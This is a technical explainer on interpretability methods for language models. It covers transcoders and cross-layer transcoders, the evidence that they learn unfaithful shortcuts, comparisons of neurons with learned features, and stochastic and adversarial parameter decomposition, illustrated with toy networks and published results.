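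At p, the layer and the transcoder give the same output but respond differently to small changes in the input. In the first three coordinates, the layer's Jacobian has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each output depends only on the corresponding input. With the datapoint feature above, all three rows of the transcoder's Jacobian are (1, 1, 1), so slightly changing any one input changes all three outputs.

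Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the example it is 6, since six entries are 1 when they should be 0.

Computing two full Jacobians for every training input would take an enormous amount of compute. It takes far less to pick a random vector v and compare J_MLP v with J_transcoder v, which are the changes in output that a small step along v would cause. On average, the squared difference between these is proportional to the full sum, and it equals the full sum if the entries of v are each +1 or −1 at random. In the example, the squared difference is 12 for two of the eight possible vectors, such as (1, 1, 1), and 4 for the other six, such as (1, 1, −1), so the average is 6.

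In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the detectors for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. But a transcoder can match the Jacobian spuriously by learning units with large weights and very negative biases. At x₁ = 1, for example, ReLU(10x₁ − 9.99) is only 0.01 but has a slope of 10. Such a unit can change the Jacobian a lot while adding almost nothing to the output or to an L1 penalty. The tanh penalty helps because it is closer to a count of active units. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each unit's contribution to the Jacobian.

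An exact match between the Jacobians of a transcoder and its layer may not be desirable. If a layer's neurons each take part in several features, its Jacobian will include small responses from features that aren't present. Olah regards these responses as a side effect of superposition that a transcoder shouldn't copy. It's hard to say how close a match to aim for, because nobody can tell which part of a mismatch comes from leaving out these responses and which part comes from a wrong mechanism. Existing transcoders are far from an exact match anyway. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and its layer in Gemma 3 4B.

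Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity. A replacement can describe the right mechanism in a clumsy way, for instance by covering a smooth curve with many separate features. Addition is a borderline case, because transcoders find a lookup table that can be accurate for each sum without being the method the model uses. In a joint report on Neuronpedia, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. They argue that transcoders can miss this structure because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

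### The one-layer-at-a-time reply

Olah argues that a set of transcoders that predicts the true residual stream after each layer, with only one nonlinearity per layer, has limited room to use different mechanisms from the original network. Similarly, two sorting programs can produce the same list with different algorithms, but if their memory contents must also agree after every step, they are probably running the same algorithm. The absolute-value layer shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a single layer. But each transcoder receives the same input vector as the layer it replaces, so it can't skip the layers before it.

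Cross-layer transcoders also have to reproduce every layer's output, which Ameisen and colleagues hope will keep them faithful, but they don't have to compute each output from the state just before it. A feature that reads the residual stream at layer 1 can write directly to the output of layer 10. Similarly, a sorting program could display the right memory contents after every step but work them all out from the original list. Matching another program at every step would then be much weaker evidence that the two use the same algorithm.

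### Two steps rewritten as one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a small network whose mechanism they had set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

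The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e = g = 1 and i = 1. If d is true instead, only e is active and i = 0.

Under enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four detected inputs for which one of the XORs is false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. The transcoder therefore computes the answer directly from the inputs, while the original network computes it entirely from the intermediate values. An ordinary transcoder trained on the second layer correctly read only e, f, g and h.

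It can be surprisingly hard to detect such a shortcut from outputs. Four units that read the inputs directly also give the right answer:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

This formula agrees with the two-layer network on all 16 inputs and whenever a, b, c and d are between −1 and 1, so new test inputs in that range would never reveal a difference. Inputs outside the range can. For example, when a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. Erasing the first layer's output would also reveal the difference, because i would always be 0 in the network but would not change in the formula. Faithfulness is therefore a stricter requirement than good predictions on new inputs.

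### Why training rewards the shortcut

Training penalizes a cross-layer feature very little for extra output vectors. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize extra output vectors at all. The tanh penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. Joining N vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, so a feature that writes to 16 layers counts as having length 4, whereas 16 separate features would have a total length of 16.

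The tanh function further increases the discount. If a feature writes to one layer and the quantity inside the tanh is 2, its penalty is 0.96. A second output vector of the same length raises the penalty to 0.99, while a second active feature would add another 0.96. The transcoder needs some active features in the first layer anyway, so using them to produce later layers' outputs as well adds little to the penalty.

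However, replacing a deep computation with a shallow one usually takes many more units, and a transcoder has a limited number. The Boolean network is a weak test of this limit, because the transcoder had 32 features per layer and there were only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table fit easily. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible for a real language model.

### Evidence from language models

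Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 Small by training cross-layer and ordinary transcoders with matching settings. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder made nearly all of the direct contribution to the most likely next token, whereas with ordinary transcoders the contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

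Both results are expected if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder might produce similar results. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to merge repeated copies of a feature, which moves features towards the early layers even if no intermediate step is lost. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different developers, so other differences in training may have contributed.

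More specific evidence comes from a case study of how Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" in the MIT software licence. The model predicts "sell" with near certainty. Ordinary transcoders showed two groups of late features involved in this prediction. One group promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them moderately changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

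Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer transcoder's graph. Its "sell" features were connected mostly to features in the first two layers, many of which simply identify tokens. The graph with the verb features suggests that general grammar helps to produce the memorised phrase, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation. The interventions make the first account more plausible by showing that the verb features can affect the tense, but they don't prove that the model relies on those features for this phrase. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct.

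Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder case in their own work. On the Copenhagen prompt from the previous section, ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. They write that if it also happens in the model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here. They also altered features in the replacement, made the same changes in the original model, and compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

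Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured how much of its output goes to later layers (as a share of the squared length of its output vectors) and how closely its detector matches that of any neuron in the layer it reads from. Features that sent a larger share of their output to later layers tended to resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They call this result preliminary. It fits the shortcut account, but a genuine feature that several layers build together might also lack a close match among the neurons of one layer.

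Despite these doubts, cross-layer transcoders have a practical advantage. In another part of the joint report on Neuronpedia, Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues find that they generally get better replacement scores than ordinary transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though the gap isn't dramatic. But the score drops only for errors, not for wrong routes, so the transcoder for the Boolean network would get a perfect score because it makes no errors.

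Lange and colleagues suggest two changes to the design, neither of which they had tested. Adding up the separate lengths of a feature's output vectors would remove the √N discount, although this wouldn't help with a plain TopK rule, which ignores length. Allowing each feature to write only to the next few layers, perhaps five, would block the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would still allow short ones and would split features that really persist through the whole model. To check a particular feature, they recommend going back to the original model and cutting the connection between the layers involved. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, but break if a later layer depends on an intermediate result from an earlier one.

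## Neurons compared with learned features

A layer's own neurons are certain to be part of its computation, but a transcoder can match the layer's outputs without working in the same way. Learned features therefore need an advantage over neurons, such as being easier to understand. Few researchers had systematically checked whether they have one before Ye and colleagues ran a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders on neurons.

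### Scoring neurons like learned features

Ye and colleagues used tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark that requires only an activation and a direction for each feature. A neuron's output vector can serve as its direction. They scored the neurons in every layer of GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the neurons with public sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP layers' outputs and, for two of the models, with transcoders. They also scored a sparse version of each layer that keeps only the 10 activations with the largest absolute values at each token.

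The table shows four of the scores for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption is high if several features share one simple concept, such as words starting with "S", so lower is better. Probing accuracy measures how well a simple classifier recognises a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from a few features. The description score is a detection score like the one used for skip transcoders. The last row is for the neurons of a transformer with random weights.

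| | Explained variance | Absorption | Probing accuracy | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 0.710 |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.768 | 0.772 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.699 | 0.087 | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Transcoder | 0.637 | 0.025 | 0.854 | 0.790 |
| Random transformer | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.798 | 0.679 |

Learned features did slightly better than neurons on probing and descriptions but worse on absorption. The gaps in probing accuracy are much smaller than the margins of error (about ±0.15 for the trained model). In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, probing accuracy was 0.876 for the neurons and 0.879 for the autoencoder.

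Keeping only the top 10 neurons brought the description score close to the autoencoder's, presumably because weak activations are harder to describe, but it also reduced the explained variance to 0.160. The transcoder had about 89 active features per token, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of unit reconstructs the output more efficiently.

Two further tests involve changing the features. In one, an edit should change a single fact, such as the continent Japan is in, and leave other facts alone. Edits changed the intended fact about 1% of the time or less with every method, so neither neurons nor learned features passed. In the other, removing 20 features should stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as gender when guessing someone's profession. The autoencoder scored 0.170, the transcoder 0.104 and the neurons 0.041. This is the largest relative lead for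 learned features, but Ye and colleagues treat it with caution because the scores vary a lot with the number of features removed.

One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing where they came from.

| | Concept | Surface pattern | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 9 | 6 | 35 |
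| Transcoder | 11 | 16 | 23 |

More of the transcoder's units than neurons had a clear pattern, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the extra units responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word or mixtures of digits and letters. For each of the four kinds of unit, only about a fifth of the sample responded to concepts. The rater also guessed where each unit came from, and was right for 86% of ordinary neurons, which were recognizable by their small and variable activations, but for only 13% to 28% of the other units. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

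### An untrained transformer does almost as well

The random transformer's probing accuracy is 0.798, only 0.029 below the trained neurons' and 0.048 below the autoencoder's. Guessing would give 0.5, so an untrained network achieves most of the best scores' improvement over chance. It also scores higher than the top 10 neurons of the trained model, both here and in Llama 3.1 8B.

This is less surprising given how the test works. It picks the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, then trains a classifier on them. Even a random transformer always starts from the same vector for the same token, so a random detector will respond more to some words than to others. Among 9,216 such detectors, a few will happen to respond to words common in, say, positive reviews. Ye and colleagues note that the classifier may learn unintended signals in the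 data.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with description scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. They fell to near chance when the same token got a new random vector each time it appeared, which suggests that consistent token vectors are enough to produce describable features. But features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

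An autoencoder can also score well on probing when part of it is random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed an autoencoder's output directions at random values and trained only its other parameters. At one level of sparsity, this autoencoder scored 0.70 on probing with a single feature, the same as a fully trained one. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. Fixing the directions did worsen reconstruction, lowering the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison. They did not test transcoders.

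Neurons and learned features score almost the same in probing, but this is weak evidence that they describe the trained model equally well. Probing barely separates a trained model from a random one, so it could also miss a real difference between neurons and learned features.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of neurons and transcoder features directly. They split each gated neuron into a positive and a negative side, each with a single approximate detector, as described earlier. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its detector and output vector both have a high cosine with those of the same neuron. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. Both thresholds are far above chance. In Gemma 3 4B, the best match for a random direction among all 20,480 detectors in a layer would have a cosine below 0.1. In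 most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a cluster clearly separate from the other features.

They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the results for four Gemma 3 models, whose transcoders all have about 262,000 features per layer. An activation here means one feature being active on one token.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share of features, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of features, second half | Share of activations, second half |
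|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

The "one layer" columns describe the layer two thirds of the way through each model and use the 0.6 threshold. The "second half" columns average over all the layers in the second half and use 0.7. Neuron features account for more of the activations in larger models by the first measure, but their share stays around half by the second. Across all 13 transcoders, the second-half share ranged from 14% to 59% and was above half in seven. Neuron features were usually less common in the first half of a model.

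Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the growing share of neuron features to the fixed size of the transcoders, since larger models have more neurons to copy. But the number of neurons per layer only triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the share of neuron features rises about five- or sixfold, so there must be another cause.

Neuron features also behave like their neurons. A neuron's activation predicts very well whether its feature is active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. (AUC is the probability that the neuron's activation ranks a random token where the feature is active above one where it isn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.) In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron is among the 32 strongest neurons. The transcoder therefore seems to keep the clearest part of what the neuron responds to and drop the rest.

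### Counting features and counting activations

Ye and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They searched for the neuron most similar to the output vector of each transcoder feature in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The highest cosine similarity was below 0.3 for 66% of the 16,384 features and above 0.9 for only 3.2%. They suggested that the transcoder might have split the neurons' patterns into simpler ones, or might have learned features that the layer doesn't have.

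The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues counted features, while Shabalin and Piotrowski counted activations to get their larger figures. Suppose a transcoder has 100 features. Ten of them copy neurons and are each active on 9% of tokens, while the other 90 are each active on 1%. The ten that copy neurons then produce half of all activations, although they are only a tenth of the features. In the real transcoders, features that copy neurons are on average more than ten times as active as the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted features, and in every transcoder most of them matched no neuron.

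Smaller differences between the studies could also help explain why Ye and colleagues found fewer matches. Nearly a third of the features in their study had a best cosine between 0.3 and 0.9, and some of these would pass a threshold of 0.6. Their formula also compares each feature only with the positive direction of a neuron's output vector, so a feature that points in the negative direction would seem to match no neuron. And they studied a layer in the middle of the model, around where neuron features start to become common.

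The count of activations matters more than the count of features for explaining a typical output, because it reflects which units are active on a typical token. The count of features matters more for listing everything a layer can respond to, because a rare feature may be essential on the few inputs that activate it.

### The features that match no neuron

If the other features describe something real in the layer, they should help the transcoder respond to small input changes as the layer does. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by splitting the Jacobian comparison from the previous section, in which a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B reached a cosine similarity of about 0.3, between the neuron features and the other features. In layer 22, the neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features alone reached about 0.05. In the late layers, the model's own strongest neurons scored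 0.1 to 0.2 higher than a transcoder with the same number of active units.

This test is harder to pass for features that combine several neurons. Suppose two neurons have the detectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each writes the same vector that it reads, and the two are always equally active. One feature that reads (1, 1) and writes (½, ½) then always gives the same output as the two neurons. But both rows of its Jacobian are (½, ½), while the layer's are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine between the two Jacobians is only 0.71. If each feature combined n such neurons, the cosine would fall by a factor of √n. Groups of 36 neurons would lower a score of 0.3 to 0.05, and the groups that Shafran and colleagues found by matrix factorisation had about 92. A low score could therefore mean that each feature combines many neurons. Features that combined only four would score about 0.15 if they covered the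 layer as well as the neuron features do. The test also covers only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether larger interventions have the same effect in the transcoder and the layer.

Another test is to train the same sparse autoencoder twice from different random starting weights. If the features belong to the model being decomposed, both runs should find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They counted a feature as shared if its detector and output vector each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the two runs shared only 30%. Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions, so a feature that is easy to describe may not reappear in another run.

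Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In transcoders with 262,000 features, about 89% of the neuron features reappeared in the second run, compared with about 3% of the others. Adding more features barely helped. A transcoder with a million features shared only about 22,000 with its counterpart from the other run, close to the 20,480 you get by counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron in the layer separately.

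However, the result depends on the type of transcoder. When they used JumpReLU instead, about 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared, and only about 13,000 features copied neurons. At least 54,000 features were therefore stable without matching any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these. The Gemma transcoders in the table above also use JumpReLU, so their stable features may not be mostly neuron features either.

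Features that don't reappear across training runs may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 and compared features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs with those that reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But the unstable directions from different runs lay in much the same subspace. Each run had apparently described that subspace with different axes, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If transcoders behave similarly, an unstable feature could be an arbitrary piece of something the layer represents.

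The starting weights also affect the directions of the learned detectors. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, the detectors of neuron features had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions by the end of training, whereas those of the other features still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. This partly explains why the other features rarely reappeared, since a detector that stays near its random start is unlikely to match one that started elsewhere. In the one JumpReLU transcoder they checked, the detectors of most features still in use had turned far from their starting directions, whether or not the features matched neurons.

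Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized a TopK transcoder's detectors as noisy copies of the neurons' detectors. After training, 92% of its detectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron's, compared with 11% after a random start. In a similar pair of transcoders, the neuron start left 20.9% of the variance unexplained and the random start left 19.5%. Very different sets of detectors can therefore reconstruct the layer about equally well, and which set the usual training produces depends largely on where it starts.

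A low cosine also doesn't prove that a replacement ignores a neuron. In another experiment, an ordinary gated layer was trained to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The new layer had as many neurons as the original, so it could have copied every one, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match. With half as many neurons, the share fell to 28.2%. The smaller layers still reproduced part of what the unmatched neurons did by combining several of their own.

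### Counting characters and adding numbers

Shabalin and Piotrowski also revisited behaviours other researchers had already explained. Gurnee and colleagues had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how far along a line of text the model is, which helps it predict line breaks. To look for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at fixed widths. In layer 20, they picked the eight features whose activations peaked most clearly at a particular position in the line. Seven of them each closely followed the activation of a single neuron, and most of these also matched that neuron's weights. However, a looser search across all layers found 142 features with a peak, of which only 27 copied neurons.

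The second case is addition. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write into the same small subspace as the neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, almost as much as removing the neurons.

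Of the 87 features, 63 have output vectors that closely match one of the 28 neurons, and 24 match less well. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing the 24 had no noticeable effect. The paper concludes that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training, but this doesn't explain why removing both groups lowers accuracy so much more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 may instead act as a partial backup for the 63.

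### Where learned features do better

Neurons reconstruct a layer's output less accurately than learned features when only a few units are active. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than if they had always predicted the layer's average output. They then trained a matrix to correct the neurons' combined output. The corrected neurons kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but still had a substantially higher reconstruction error. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. But the comparison favours neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the matrix, but not the transcoders, partly to preserve the model's predictions.

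Learned features have their clearest advantage over neurons in recognising specific phrases. Across 113 probing tasks, the best single neuron had an average AUC 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the best single transcoder feature in each of the eight models tested. The tasks on which features did better consistently involved recognising a two-word phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security", against texts that contained only one of the two words.

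In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron detected the phrases with an average AUC of 0.891, and eight neurons together reached 0.991. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked up the text that most activated each chosen unit, it contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. The neurons scored well because they were mainly responding to something else that happened to separate the test examples. Some transcoders also did poorly on this check, with 21.7% for one trained on Qwen 3 4B with a special method and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one.

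Neurons also become harder to interpret at lower activations. In another test, a language model received ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to assign a new excerpt to one of the two units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from its full range of activations. All of Shabalin and Piotrowski's interpretability scores come from automated tests like this one, with no systematic human ratings.

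A prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red" shows how a transcoder can separate meanings that neurons mix. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the word activates three neurons. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". By contrast, a TopK transcoder has features whose strongest examples all contain "red". Their output vectors are roughly weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors. For one feature, a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's output vector, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone. The feature seems to use the colour neuron to pick out the "red" meaning of the neuron that responds to "red" and "transparent". The public transcoder for the same layer separated these meanings less well, since one of its features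 was active on both "red" and "transparent", like the neuron it copied.

These comparisons might differ for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading open models. Each of their MLP layers consists of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which are active on any token. A layer can therefore have far more neurons than in the dense models studied here. In Gemma 4 26B, the strongest example of the chosen neuron contained the two-word phrase 20.1% of the time, close to the better Qwen transcoder. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, half as many as a typical transcoder has features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder of the usual kind on such a layer, it copied only about a quarter of the neurons. They recommend using at least four times as many features as neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models.

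## Splitting weight matrices into read and write directions

A transcoder is a second network, so its features may compute things that the original layer doesn't. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices. Like the factorisations described earlier, it writes each matrix W as a sum Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, each with a read direction v_c and a write direction u_c. A subcomponent has no nonlinearity, so its output is nearly always nonzero, and a separate trained function is needed to predict which subcomponents are necessary at each token.

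Splitting a matrix by its singular vectors doesn't take into account what the rest of the network does with the output. Parameter decomposition optimizes the split so that the whole model needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.

### More pieces than dimensions

Suppose a layer has a two-dimensional input and three ReLU neurons without biases. The rows of W_in are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. Multiplying W_in by the input (1, 0) gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0).

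We can split W_in into three subcomponents, one per row. For the input (1, 0), the second and third contribute only negative numbers, which ReLU sets to zero. We could delete both, or delete one and halve the other, and the neurons' activations would still be (1, 0, 0). By symmetry, an input along any of the three directions needs only one subcomponent.

The matrix has rank 2, so its singular value decomposition has only two pieces. In one valid choice, the first piece reads (1, 0) and writes (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the second reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 0.87, −0.87). The input (1, 0) needs only the first piece, but the other two inputs need both. So allowing more pieces than the rank gives a simpler account of each input. In this example the subcomponents are the neurons' own detectors, but in general a subcomponent can involve many neurons.

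### Three versions of the method

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), used components that were each as large as the whole network. It estimated from gradients how much each component mattered for an input, then trained the top k to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) criticises this method because it uses a lot of memory, requires choosing k in advance and relies on gradient estimates that are often poor. The stochastic version uses rank-one subcomponents and trains a function to predict which ones are needed for each input. It tests the predictions by weakening the other subcomponents by random amounts. This recovered the known mechanisms in all the paper's toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that random tests miss harmful combinations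 of weakened subcomponents. Its adversarial version (VPD) also searches for the worst combinations, and was used to decompose a small language model.

### Causal importance

VPD assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 at each token. If g_c is 0, one should be able to remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the model's predictions. If g_c is 1, one shouldn't be able to remove any of it. To test these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

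m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g_c = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g_c = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The model then runs with Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ in place of W, using different masks at different positions.

A subcomponent can activate strongly on an input and still be causally unimportant if a later step discards what it wrote, as ReLU does in the example above.

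The function that predicts causal importance is itself a transformer, trained together with the subcomponents. It reads the original model's activations at every layer and position, including later positions. The dimensions given in the paper imply that it has over 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It doesn't compute the model's output, but its predictions don't explain why a subcomponent matters on one token and not on another.

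### The five losses

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance function on a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the most harmful masks a search can find |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents |
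| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Delta penalty | The squared difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents |

The two reconstruction losses use KL divergence to measure changes in next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For the adversarial loss, gradient ascent adjusts the numbers r_c to make the divergence as large as possible.

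Without the importance loss, the importance function could give every subcomponent a value of 1, which would leave nothing to remove. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, an importance of 0.5 adds 0.76 to the loss, so the loss is close to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The frequency loss discourages unrelated mechanisms from sharing a subcomponent. Suppose two mechanisms write the same vector u but read different directions v_A and v_B. Their sum, u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ, is still rank one, so VPD could treat them as a single subcomponent. If each mechanism matters on a different 100 tokens in a batch, the importance loss is the same either way, because one subcomponent used 200 times adds as much as two used 100 times each. The frequency loss multiplies each use by log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of times that subcomponent is used. This gives the split version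 a lower penalty, 200 × 6.66 = 1,332, than the merged version, 200 × 7.65 = 1,530. Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one for positive activations and one for negative, much like the gated neurons described earlier.

The delta penalty keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. VPD treats the remainder, Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, as an extra piece that always has zero importance. With Δ included, the pieces add up to W exactly, but the model also has to work without it.

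### Why every subset has to work

VPD requires the predictions to stay the same whichever unimportant subcomponents are removed, not only when all of them are removed at once. If two subcomponents add 5 and −5 along the same direction, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so VPD counts both as important.

A decomposition that works as a lookup table would also pass the weaker test on all the training data, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model works. For each training input, one could invent a separate piece that produces the right output and treat it as important only for that input, then add one more piece so that the sum is W.

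A small example shows how the stricter rule excludes this. Suppose W copies its two-dimensional input, and the data include (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A genuine split has one piece per coordinate, so the second input needs both. A lookup table could give each input x its own piece x xᵀ, which returns x exactly, so each input needs only one piece. But if we also switch on the second input's piece while the model processes (1, 0), it adds (0.64, 0.48), and the output becomes (1.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). The same rule would penalise datapoint features like the one in Olah's toy model.

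The stricter rule also means that if one set of subcomponents explains one input and another set explains a second, the union of the two sets must explain both.

In one test, the small language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that kept this prediction with everything else removed. They found six, which raised the probability to 0.895, but adversarial masks on the other subcomponents pushed it below 0.0005. When the search included adversarial masks, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under such masks was 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the earlier work on finding small circuits by removing everything else has the same weakness.

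The rule can also be too strict. Suppose 100 subcomponents that aren't needed for an input each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity at random. Together they typically change it by about 0.1. An adversary who removes only the negative ones can raise the change to about 0.5, even though the model uses none of them. To prevent this, the evaluation applies the same values r_c to a whole batch of texts, so that the search can exploit only flaws common to many of them.

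### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on the Pile, a large collection of text. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at any one position. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

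| Subcomponents used (without Δ) | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

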